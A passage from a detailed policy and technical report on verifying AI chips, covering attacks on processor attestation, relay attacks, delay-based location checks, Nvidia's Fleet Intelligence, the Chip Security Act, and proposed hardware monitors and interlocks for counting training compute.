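In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply or clock so that it makes a mistake at a critical moment. Shen and Qin describe a 2021 attack in which Buhren and colleagues used voltage faults to make AMD's Secure Processor skip its signature check and accept malicious firmware. This gave them the secrets behind the attestation keys on three generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The attacker usually has to open the server's case, but not the chip. Each chip has its own secret, so an attacker has to repeat the attack on each chip. The first startup code is permanent, so AMD cannot correct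 it in chips already sold.

An attacker can defeat attestation without physical access if a signature check is flawed. According to Shen and Qin, the EntrySign attack exploited weak cryptography in AMD's update mechanism to load arbitrary microcode. AMD released updates with higher security version numbers, so a verifier can require a corrected version. AMD did the same for several other software attacks. One of these, StackWarp, published in 2026, could make a protected virtual machine run the wrong instructions or corrupt its data.

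Shen and Qin's own attack is more serious because no such update can repair it. It affects Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP. AMD designed Milan so that a key stolen from old firmware would not work for newer firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, and firmware with security version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, receives a seed that the chip obtains by hashing the root repeatedly. Simplified:

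seed for version *v* = H applied (255 − *v*) times to the root seed

The seed for a higher firmware version takes fewer hashes to derive. An attacker who steals the seed for version 20 can hash it once to get the seed for version 19, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the one for version 21. The design therefore limits the damage from a flaw in old firmware, as long as nobody obtains the root seed.

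Shen and Qin obtained the root seed. They first used a flaw in the permanent startup code to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly protected them against writing, which was enough to recover the seed. The attack requires no special equipment, but the attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which the management controller can provide. With the root seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

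AMD replied in April 2026 that one of its experts did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack depends on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. The first step does depend on it, but an owner can reinstall old firmware at will, and the versioned keys were meant to make this harmless. Once the attacker has the root seed, an inspector can no longer tell from the attestation report which firmware the machine is running. Shen and Qin propose write protection in the hardware and changes to the permanent code, both of which require new chips. They tested only Milan, so the result does not show that later generations have the same flaw. An inspector could refuse SEV-SNP reports from Milan processors, but an operator with thousands of them would have to replace the servers or accept some other form of inspection.

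### Opening the chip

An attacker who cannot obtain a key through software or from the memory bus might open the chip's package and examine the circuits. A laboratory could in principle read a GPU's identity key from its fuses this way. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. They consider the attacks difficult because modern GPUs have many dense layers and an attempt is likely to destroy the chip.

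The memory inside the package might be an easier target than the fuses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt this memory, while the next-generation B100 does. Anyone who managed to tap the connections inside an H100's package could therefore read models and data directly, but they would get the attestation key only if the GPU also kept it in that memory.

These are inferences from how the chips work, and none of the attacks described above involved opening a GPU. Researchers have demonstrated other attacks on accelerators. Gu and colleagues cite studies that reconstructed AI models from traffic on memory and PCIe connections, before encryption made this harder. They also cite studies of electromagnetic emissions, leaks through shared caches, flaws in how one GPU is divided among several users, and injected code. Most of the attacks on the GPU itself assume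 that the attacker and victim share direct access to it. These attacks threaten secrets and correct operation, but they do not copy the GPU's identity.

If a laboratory did recover one GPU's identity key, destroying the chip in the process might be worthwhile, because the laboratory could still use the key to sign attestation reports as if the GPU existed.

### Tampering before delivery

An attacker can also alter a server before it reaches its owner. Shen and Qin showed that their code could run on the Secure Processor while the rest of the machine started normally. They infer a supply-chain risk for EPYC customers who do not use SEV-SNP attestation, and for buyers of one series of AMD workstation processors that has the same startup flaw but no versioned keys. They do not report that anyone has delivered an altered machine. AMD recommends that owners reinstall the official firmware image.

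BadRAM suggests a similar route, in which a reseller with brief access to a memory module could change its stated size before selling it. This is also an inference, and servers with AMD's corrected firmware should detect the change at startup. A seller could also copy a processor's attestation key before delivery. Sakurai recommends that the new owner clear the old identity data, which Intel's SGX Factory Reset function does.

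Changes made to a chip at the factory are the hardest to find. SEV-SNP relies on the assumption that AMD's manufacturing process has added no hidden access to the chip, and a signed report cannot test this because the same chip produces the report.

In all these cases the buyer is the victim, but under an inspection agreement the buyer may want the tampered parts. The buyer could order altered modules, or fit them after the inspector has left, so clean purchase records would be weak evidence that the hardware is unaltered.

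### One key and many false reports

An attacker who steals a signing key once can then forge any number of reports at any time, so checking more often or at random times does not stop the forgery. If an operator uses one stolen key to answer for 1,000 servers, for example, switching from daily to hourly checks only increases the number of forged reports from 1,000 to 24,000 a day.

A list of chip identifiers limits this abuse. Sakurai explains that the vendor's certificate ties an attestation key to the chip it came from, so a forger with one key cannot impersonate 1,000 chips. The operator would need a key from each chip, but an owner-operator has physical access to all of its servers. At three minutes each, extracting keys from 1,000 servers would take 50 hours of work, not counting preparation or mistakes. Each server could then run any software the operator chose and still attest under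 its own, correctly registered identity.

The usual remedy is revocation. The vendor publishes a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept, and each verifier checks it before accepting a report. The check takes almost no time. In Sakurai's prototype, which uses a separate list kept by the organisation that owns the machines, it added less than one millisecond.

Discovering the theft is much harder. A false report carries a valid signature, and an interposer may leave no trace on the machine. The verifier might notice a contradiction, such as two reports from the same moment that give different contents for the same chip, or a report from a server that is away for repair. An honest owner who finds signs of an intruder can ask for revocation, but a dishonest operator has no reason to disclose the theft. Sakurai warns that the vendor may take time to act even after it learns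 of the problem, so he proposes that organisations keep their own revocation lists. An inspectorate with such a list could also stop accepting a chip on the day it suspected a problem, without the vendor's agreement.

Revocation also works badly against a weakness that affects a whole generation of processors. Chuang and colleagues believe that their results affect nearly all TEE servers on sale at the time. If an inspectorate revoked every chip whose key could be extracted, it would reject all the honest machines along with the compromised ones. If it waited for evidence against individual chips, it may never get any.

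### Recovering through firmware

If a firmware update can fix the flaw, the vendor can restore trust without replacing hardware, because stolen keys become useless once verifiers require the new version.

AMD's response to BadRAM gives some idea of how long a fix takes. The fix had two parts: a startup firmware update, dated July 2024 for Milan and August for the next generation, and an SEV firmware update, dated October 1. AMD announced the flaw ten weeks later, on December 10. Server makers had to include the startup firmware in their own updates, and operators then had to install it and restart their machines. An inspectorate that raised its minimum firmware version on the day of the announcement would have failed every server whose manufacturer or operator was late. If it had waited, it would have kept accepting machines with a publicly known flaw.

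Firmware recovery does not help against TEE.fail. The researchers took their key from a fully updated machine, and they report that Intel considers it impossible to fix the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. A new firmware version would give the machine new attestation keys, but the operator could attach the interposer again and extract those too. Recovery also does not help once somebody has copied a Milan chip's root seed, because the thief can calculate the seed for every future firmware version.

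### Encryption with integrity and freshness

A lasting correction would change the encryption itself. The processor could add a counter that increases with every write:

ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

The same data would then produce a different ciphertext each time, so an observer could no longer recognise it. The processor could also store a short authentication tag with each block of memory. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the tag, so a mismatch would reveal altered data. An attacker might still restore an old block together with its old counter and tag, so the processor has to protect the counters as well. It can arrange them in a tree, in which each level authenticates the one below, and keep the top of the tree inside the chip.

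This protection takes up memory and time. In a simple design, each 64-byte block of memory has an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, which together take up 25 per cent as much memory as the data. The upper levels of the tree add almost 2 per cent more. If each part of the tree covers eight parts of the level below, 512 megabytes of data need eight levels and one terabyte needs twelve. In the worst case, the processor checks every level before it can use a single block. Keeping recently used counters inside the chip avoids most of these checks, but programs that jump around in a large memory still slow down.

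Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with each write, and Sakurai notes that it resisted this class of attack. Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues explain that the change to deterministic encryption was meant to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. They think combining the larger size with the older guarantees needs more research. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two principled defences. One is strong cryptography, which they observe that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, which leaves no slot for an interposer but makes the amount of memory fixed and limited.

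Where a processor keeps its counters also matters. *Hello Again* (2026) examines laptops that use counters in a separate flash chip to stop anyone from restoring old security data. It describes an interposer built for the connection to that chip and reports weaknesses in how both Intel's and AMD's systems use the counters. Server memory is a different application, but the case illustrates why the top of a counter tree has to stay inside the processor.

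Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even if a vendor announced one soon, it would apply only to new processors, and data centres would keep using the old ones for years. Since TEE.fail, some TEE network operators have therefore begun to check a processor's location, or to accept only individual processors they know are in a secure building.

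## Tying a report to one machine and one place

A genuine signature shows that a genuine chip answered the verifier's challenge, but not that it was the chip under inspection. In a relay attack, the operator passes the challenge to a different, genuine machine and presents its answer as coming from the machine under inspection. For example, if server A runs forbidden software, the operator could pass its challenge to an identical server B in the next room that runs approved software.

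1. The verifier sends a nonce to server A.
2. A program on A forwards the nonce to B.
3. B measures its own firmware, signs the measurements together with the nonce, and returns the report to A.
4. A passes the report to the verifier.

The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the measurements match the reference values. The operator hasn't stolen a key or broken any cryptography. Checking more often doesn't help, because B can answer every new challenge. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used this kind of relay to pass off another computer's GPU report as their own.

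Because a report doesn't show which server or building contains the chip, the verifier has to establish that in some other way.

### Binding the CPU and GPU in one session

A simple precaution is to put the same nonce in the CPU's report and the GPU's report. This shows that both chips answered after the verifier sent its challenge, but they could still be in different buildings. A stronger method ties both reports to encrypted connections.

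1. A program inside the confidential virtual machine generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The program asks the CPU for a report that includes the verifier's nonce and a hash of the new public key. Intel's TDX reports have a 64-byte field for data of this kind.
3. The verifier checks the report and opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can complete.
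4. The program opens a separate encrypted session with the GPU and confirms that the GPU at the other end holds the key that signed the GPU's report. It then sends work only through that session.

If server A forwards the verifier's messages to B, the verifier gets an encrypted connection to B, and A cannot read or alter the traffic. This is enough for a customer who wants to send confidential data to a protected machine, because the data goes to B and stays protected there. It is much less useful to an inspector, who sends no work and wants to know what A is doing, because B can complete the exchange correctly while A continues a forbidden training run.

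The binding also fails if the operator can forge the CPU's report, because the operator can then put any public key in it.

### Lists of approved devices

The verifier can also keep a list of approved chips and require a report from one particular chip. B's report can then no longer pass for A's, because it carries B's identifier.

A relay can corrupt the list while it is being compiled. If an inspector beside server A requests its identifier, A can forward the request to server B and display B's response. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from every network, including any wireless link, before reading the identifier. The entry is then reliable on the day of the visit, but the operator could later move the chip to another country and forward its challenges there, and the list would not reveal the move. The list also does not cover chips the inspector has never seen.

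Some blockchain projects have adopted device lists and location checks since TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues cite an initiative called Proof of Cloud, which is meant to let a user confirm that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre. This suits a network whose members distrust one another but are willing to trust a large cloud provider. It is of little use to an inspector who suspects the cloud provider.

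### Fingerprints in place of keys

Lists and sessions both fail if somebody copies a chip's key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is meant to make copying much harder. It is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, random differences between chips that the manufacturer cannot control or reproduce. Before delivery, the verifier sends the circuit many challenges and records the responses. Later it sends one of those challenges again and compares the new response with the recorded one, allowing for some noise. It uses each recorded challenge for only one such check, because an eavesdropper could replay an old response.

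The circuit that Sadeghi and colleagues proposed for small devices works on this principle, but a GPU without such a circuit would need a redesign. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying GPUs by fingerprints of their existing hardware. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

A method that makes no errors in a small test could still misidentify many GPUs in a large fleet. If it makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 perfect trials, the rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 misidentified GPUs in a fleet of 100,000. A fingerprint also has to remain recognisable as the GPU ages and its temperature changes.

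Even a perfect fingerprint does not stop a relay attack, because the genuine chip can still respond from somewhere else. The verifier needs evidence of how far away the chip is to detect this.

### Location by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip in a data centre. The signals are too weak to get through the walls, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The main alternative uses trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that whatever produced it is nearby.

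The maximum distance is

distance ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Here *T* is the measured round trip, *p* is the shortest time in which the chip could have prepared its answer, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms), so a round trip of 10 ms with no known processing time limits the distance to

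200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

If the chip spent 4 ms preparing the answer, it is at most 600 km away. A verifier that doesn't know the processing time has to assume that the signal was traveling for all 10 ms. Each millisecond of unknown processing time therefore adds 100 km to the limit.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per ms, faster than signals in fibre, so an operator with a chain of microwave towers could answer sooner than the fibre calculation allows. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, which increases every distance limit by half.

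| Round trip | Known processing time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | None | 400 km | 600 km |
| 10 ms | None | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 10 ms | 4 ms | 600 km | 900 km |
| 20 ms | None | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

An operator can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a distant chip cannot appear close. A nearby chip can appear distant if the operator holds back its answer, the network is congested or the cable route is indirect, so a slow answer does not prove smuggling. Because congestion only adds delay, the landmark can reduce its effect by sending many challenges and keeping the shortest time.

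Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip there would need almost 20 ms to answer by fibre and about 13 ms by radio, so an answer within 10 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Such an answer does not show whether the chip is in Johor, Kuala Lumpur or much of Indonesia. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one, but cannot narrow it to a single building.

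Places near a border are harder. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so with a landmark in Hanoi even an answer in 1.5 ms would not rule out China. At this scale the processing time matters a great deal, and an ordinary attestation report takes time to collect and sign. A protocol can leave the signing out of the timed step:

1. The chip picks a random number *r* and sends the landmark a hash of it.
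2. The landmark sends a nonce and starts its clock.
3. The chip combines the nonce with *r* bit by bit, which takes almost no time, and returns the result. The landmark stops the clock.
4. The chip reveals *r* and signs a record of the whole exchange.
5. The landmark checks the signature, the hash and the quick answer against one another.

A helper near the landmark cannot give the quick answer without knowing *r*, so the chip's protected firmware has to choose *r* and produce the quick answer itself. If the host's software did this, the operator could send *r* to the helper in advance. The landmark also has to measure the delay, because if a program on the host measured and reported it, an administrator could change the number.

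### What an extracted key does to the test

The delay limits the distance to the device that holds the key, which may not be the GPU. Suppose an operator extracts the attestation key from a GPU, ships the GPU to China and loads the key into a small computer in Johor. The computer answers the Singapore landmark within 1 ms, so the GPU appears to be no more than 100 km away by fibre, even though all the signatures are valid and the calculation is correct. The protocol with the quick answer fails in the same way, because the small computer can choose its own *r* and sign the record with the stolen key.

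Tee and Happel propose fingerprints because they are concerned that keys can be physically extracted. The concern is sound, but Chuang and colleagues extracted their keys from Intel CPUs and never had the GPU's own key. A delay test that relies on the GPU's key is therefore safer, for now, than one that relies on the CPU's. The test still has to come from firmware that the host cannot alter.

Estimates of the cost vary. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. But IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up a scheme and running it for several years would cost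 under $1 million. The lower figure seems plausible only for a scheme with few new landmarks. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so a scheme may not need many servers of its own.

These sums are small compared with the scale of the smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article introduces a study of location checks by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the study found pings, which are timed exchanges with a landmark, to be the cheapest option. It also describes pings as harder to evade than site inspections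 or sworn statements.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main system in use that is claimed to verify where AI chips are. It combines ordinary monitoring software with signed reports from the GPU, and the two deserve very different levels of trust.

The operator installs a host agent with administrator rights on each server. The agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia (2026), these readings cover the state of the CPU, disks, network, drivers and containers (packaged programs), as well as the usual GPU readings. The agent does not change the host's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, which lets customers see what data leaves their servers but does not prove to an inspector that the operator is running the published version.

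For the daily or on-demand integrity check, the agent collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail.

| Information | Where it comes from | Can the host's administrator falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilisation, errors | Host agent | Yes |
| State of the CPU, drivers, network and containers | Host agent | Yes |
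| GPU firmware and configuration | Measurements signed by the GPU | Not without a key or a flaw in the GPU |
| Which GPU answered | The GPU's certificate | Not without a key, but the administrator can relay the request to another GPU |
| Which server or site contains the GPU | Not part of the GPU's signed measurements | Yes, if the service relies on the operator's own records or on readings from the agent |

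Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed check. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can run the agent, but the service then receives only the agent's readings. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the agent, says that Fleet Intelligence attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. On these systems, no report from the CPU's TEE verifies the software that requests the GPU's evidence. An administrator could alter that software and send the request to a GPU in another server. Nvidia could detect the substitution if it compared the GPU's identifier with a reliable record of where each GPU belongs.

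How the software establishes location is much less clear. Before the release, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia does not mention this measurement in its description of the released service. It says customers can view their GPUs by "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the operator supplies the location at enrolment, the zone is declared rather than measured. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

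### The requirement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that the planned site visits continue an existing practice.

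The tool covers 100,000 or more GPUs, roughly a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs the new requirement applies to, according to Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri*, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the tool covers. Nor has it said when the requirement takes effect or how it will check location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar adds that the company has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing.

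These omissions matter because whoever receives a smuggled chip has no reason to install the agent. The useful signal is a chip that Nvidia sold to a cloud company and that never reports, or stops reporting, which Nvidia can detect by comparing the service's records with its sales records. Chips can also fail to report for innocent reasons, so the scheme depends on someone asking the owner for an explanation within a fixed time and visiting the site if the answer is poor. The visits would produce much better evidence if the visitors read the GPUs' identifiers with the servers disconnected from the network.

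Checking a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Trading Center gives the example of an operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives somebody else access. The server stays in the same room and passes every location check. US rules issued in November 2026 address remote access separately, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

### The Chip Security Act

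The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make location checks a legal duty rather than a supplier's condition. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 and sponsors it with Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

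By November the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said House and Senate negotiators then agreed to keep it in the final package. In early December 2026, Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it. A defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

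The law's strength will depend on which methods it accepts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, and pings through a trusted landmark server. It also let the government approve other methods. A chip's owner might comply with such a list without providing any cryptographic evidence. The amendment Huizenga (2026) drafted in June first orders an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably show that someone has diverted a chip. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and a tool like Fleet Intelligence might satisfy that wording without measuring any delay.

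The bill's sponsors argue that smugglers repeatedly get around export controls and that the technology to detect them already exists. According to Transformer, the Bureau of Industry and Security has very few resources for tracing chips through shell companies and resellers in several countries. The bill would also make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that location checks would use attestation features already in the chips and need only a software update. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could comply, though he said they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

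The semiconductor industry has objected on grounds of feasibility, cost and trust. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill again, describing the requirements as new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Critics also doubted that chipmakers could meet the original bill's 180-day deadline, because major chip design changes take two to three years. Supporters reply that the necessary key is already in the chip, and by one IAPS estimate, firmware could be ready in as little as six months.

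The objection about trust is that foreign buyers may prefer chips from a supplier such as Huawei if they believe American chips send reports to the US government. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Delay-based checks need none of these, but a buyer cannot easily confirm their absence when the firmware is closed.

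Nvidia weakened the argument about feasibility when it began to require a tool that it says can verify location. The claim that the technology is unproven is stronger, since Nvidia has not explained how the tool verifies location or published its error rate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute, identified two gaps in an earlier draft of the bill, which did not say how anyone would verify location if a TEE were compromised or what would happen to users who faked their telemetry. Both a compromised TEE and faked telemetry are possible in a system that relies on a host agent, and TEE.fail shows that an owner-operator can afford to compromise a TEE.

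Even with a reliable location check, the authorities would learn only that a chip had moved, and the bill would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027, under which operators would need a licence to run advanced processors and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online.

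## Monitors built into the chip, the board or the network connection

A chip can pass attestation and a location check while training a model that an agreement forbids. To detect this, an inspector needs a record from an embedded monitor of what the chip does after startup. Researchers have built such monitors for ordinary computers since the early 2000s, and knowing how attackers evaded them helps in judging the newer designs for accelerators.

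### Watching a kernel from a separate card

In 2004 Nick Petroni and colleagues at the University of Maryland described Copilot, a monitor on an add-in card with its own processor and memory. The card read the host's memory directly, hashed the kernel's code and compared the hashes with reference values. An intruder with full rights on the host could not stop the card or edit its reports. In tests, Copilot detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the host by less than 1 per cent.

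Copilot took snapshots, so it had a check-to-use gap. Vigilare, which Hyungon Moon and colleagues presented in 2012, closed this gap by continuously observing memory bus traffic. In their tests, it caught every short-lived change, while a snapshot monitor they built for comparison missed some.

Two years later Daehee Jang and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, showed how to evade both kinds of monitor. Their attack, like one that Pioneer did not stop, exploits the way a processor translates program addresses into physical locations. The monitors observe physical locations and work only if the kernel's data stays where it was. The attacker copies some of this data to another location, alters the copy and redirects the translation to it. The processor then uses the altered copy, while the monitor keeps checking the unchanged original. A monitor could also check the tables in memory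 that hold the translations, but the attacker can build a new set and point the processor to it by changing an internal register that a device on the memory bus cannot read.

A monitor on a card separate from the processor is hard for the host to alter, but it can end up checking memory that the system no longer uses. Designers can reduce this risk by moving the monitor into the processor, where it can read more but depends on the chip's vendor, or by putting it on a path that the data has to take. Proposals for accelerators use both approaches.

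### Four designs for accelerators

The proposals below range from counters that chips already have to an interlock, a processor that all traffic between servers must pass through.

| Design | What it can observe | Who could alter it or its reports | What it reports | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | One chip's operations, memory accesses, traffic and power | The host's administrator, who controls the software that relays the readings | Totals for that chip | In chips on sale, but meant for debugging |
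| Security blocks spread over the chip | Use of the chip against a licensed allowance | The manufacturer, or someone who can modify the circuits | Very little, since the chip simply stops when the allowance runs out | On paper |
| Guarantee processor on the board | Memory, instructions or power, depending on its connection | The parties that approve its updates, or an owner who defeats the enclosure | A signed statement that the chip's use met a rule | One prototype, which measures power |
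| Interlock at the network card | Data that enters or leaves the server | The same as for the guarantee processor | A signed statement, with a record of the work behind it | On paper, though suitable network cards exist |

Counters cost the least because they are already in the chip. Ansari describes a proposal to add logic that compares a counter with a maximum set by a licence. But it is hard to tell from a counter's total what a chip was used for, since training and answering users' questions both consist largely of the same multiplications. Cloud companies can partly overcome this by combining several readings. According to Ansari, programs that classify workloads from power, network traffic and chip utilisation have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who disguises the work. Nvidia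 also disables detailed profiling in confidential computing mode.

The security blocks take the opposite approach and build control into the chip itself. Each block is a small circuit that checks signed licences and can switch off an essential part of the chip. It has a usage allowance that falls with every authorised computation. One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up at most

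10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

An attacker who disables one block gains little, because thousands of others still stop the chip. However, the blocks are spread across the whole surface of the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. They also enforce a limit without monitoring what the chip computes, so an inspector would learn only that the chip had used up its allowance and that somebody had asked for more.

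### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure, a combination called FlexHEG. The processor would sit between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure. It could confirm in a signed statement, for example, that a company trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model. The chip's owner could then show the statement to an inspector.

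Where the processor goes is still open. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several places:

- Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and the vendor could reprogram some of them. They have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with, but outsiders cannot easily check proprietary firmware on a proprietary chip.
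- A separate card could go into a spare slot and read the accelerator's memory. Trays in Nvidia's NVL72 racks have eight slots for drives, and operators may not use all of them.
- A replacement for the server's management module would be easy to fit and could already read the board's power use, but it would not be on the main data path.
- Future memory chips might contain processors of their own, which could take snapshots of a model as it trains.

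The card in a spare slot works much like Copilot, except that it reads an accelerator's memory instead of a kernel. It has a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify what the card reads, because the data passes through several other components on the way. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory.

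Reading memory is useful only if the processor can interpret the contents. The simplest method is to record hashes of memory snapshots at random moments. An auditor later asks the developer for the full snapshots and the code and data needed to explain how each one led to the next. The audit reveals a great deal about the developer's work and takes skilled engineers a long time.

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that the software declare each operation as it happens, such as the multiplication of two blocks of numbers or the transfer of a result. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of each result and checks that it matches. To repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 1/192 of that GPU's power, which is a lot for a small auditable chip. If each accelerator runs ten operations a second and each description takes a kilobyte,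 100,000 accelerators produce one gigabyte of records a second. No single device could store the full record for long, so the processors would have to share the checking. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a language for these declarations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years.

### Putting the processor in the data path

An interlock avoids some of the difficulty, because the operator cannot give it one set of data and the accelerator another. It can work without relying on the accelerator's internal details, which also makes it easier to adapt to new chips.

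The closer the interlock is to the accelerator, the more traffic it must handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that authenticated encryption takes about 75 simple operations per byte, and compare this with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Work, as a share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |
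| Between GPUs over NVLink | 900 billion | About 3% |
| Over PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 billion | About 0.5% |

This is one reason they favour the network card. Existing cards also have encryption circuits and programmable processors, and a data centre can replace the cards without a redesign of the accelerator. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVL72 systems. However, large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be costly to replace.

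The interlocks can also determine which accelerators work together, because they control the encryption keys. The operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each interlock then creates a session key, encrypts it for the approved recipients and sends it to them. A device outside the declared group receives no key, so it cannot read the traffic. In one version, the interlocks first request permission from an outside authority, so an inspector would learn the size and layout of every cluster before it starts work. However, an attacker who breaks into one interlock can use the keys stored there to read the traffic of every device that sends data to it.

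An interlock at the network card also misses the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink inside a server or rack. An inspector would have to treat all the GPUs connected by NVLink as a single unit and find another way to learn what happens within it. In an NVL72 rack, that unit contains 72 GPUs.

### Counting operations across several accelerators

Rules on AI training often limit the number of operations used to produce a model. A company could evade such a limit by describing one large training run as several unrelated small ones, and adding up the chips' counters would not expose this. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock count every operation that could have influenced the data it holds.

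1. The operator switches all the accelerators off and on again, which clears their memory. Each interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its own count to zero.
2. As an accelerator works, its interlock increases that accelerator's count.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its full log, with a separate count for every accelerator that could have contributed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
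5. When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate with the log. The total for that data is the sum of the counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
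| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
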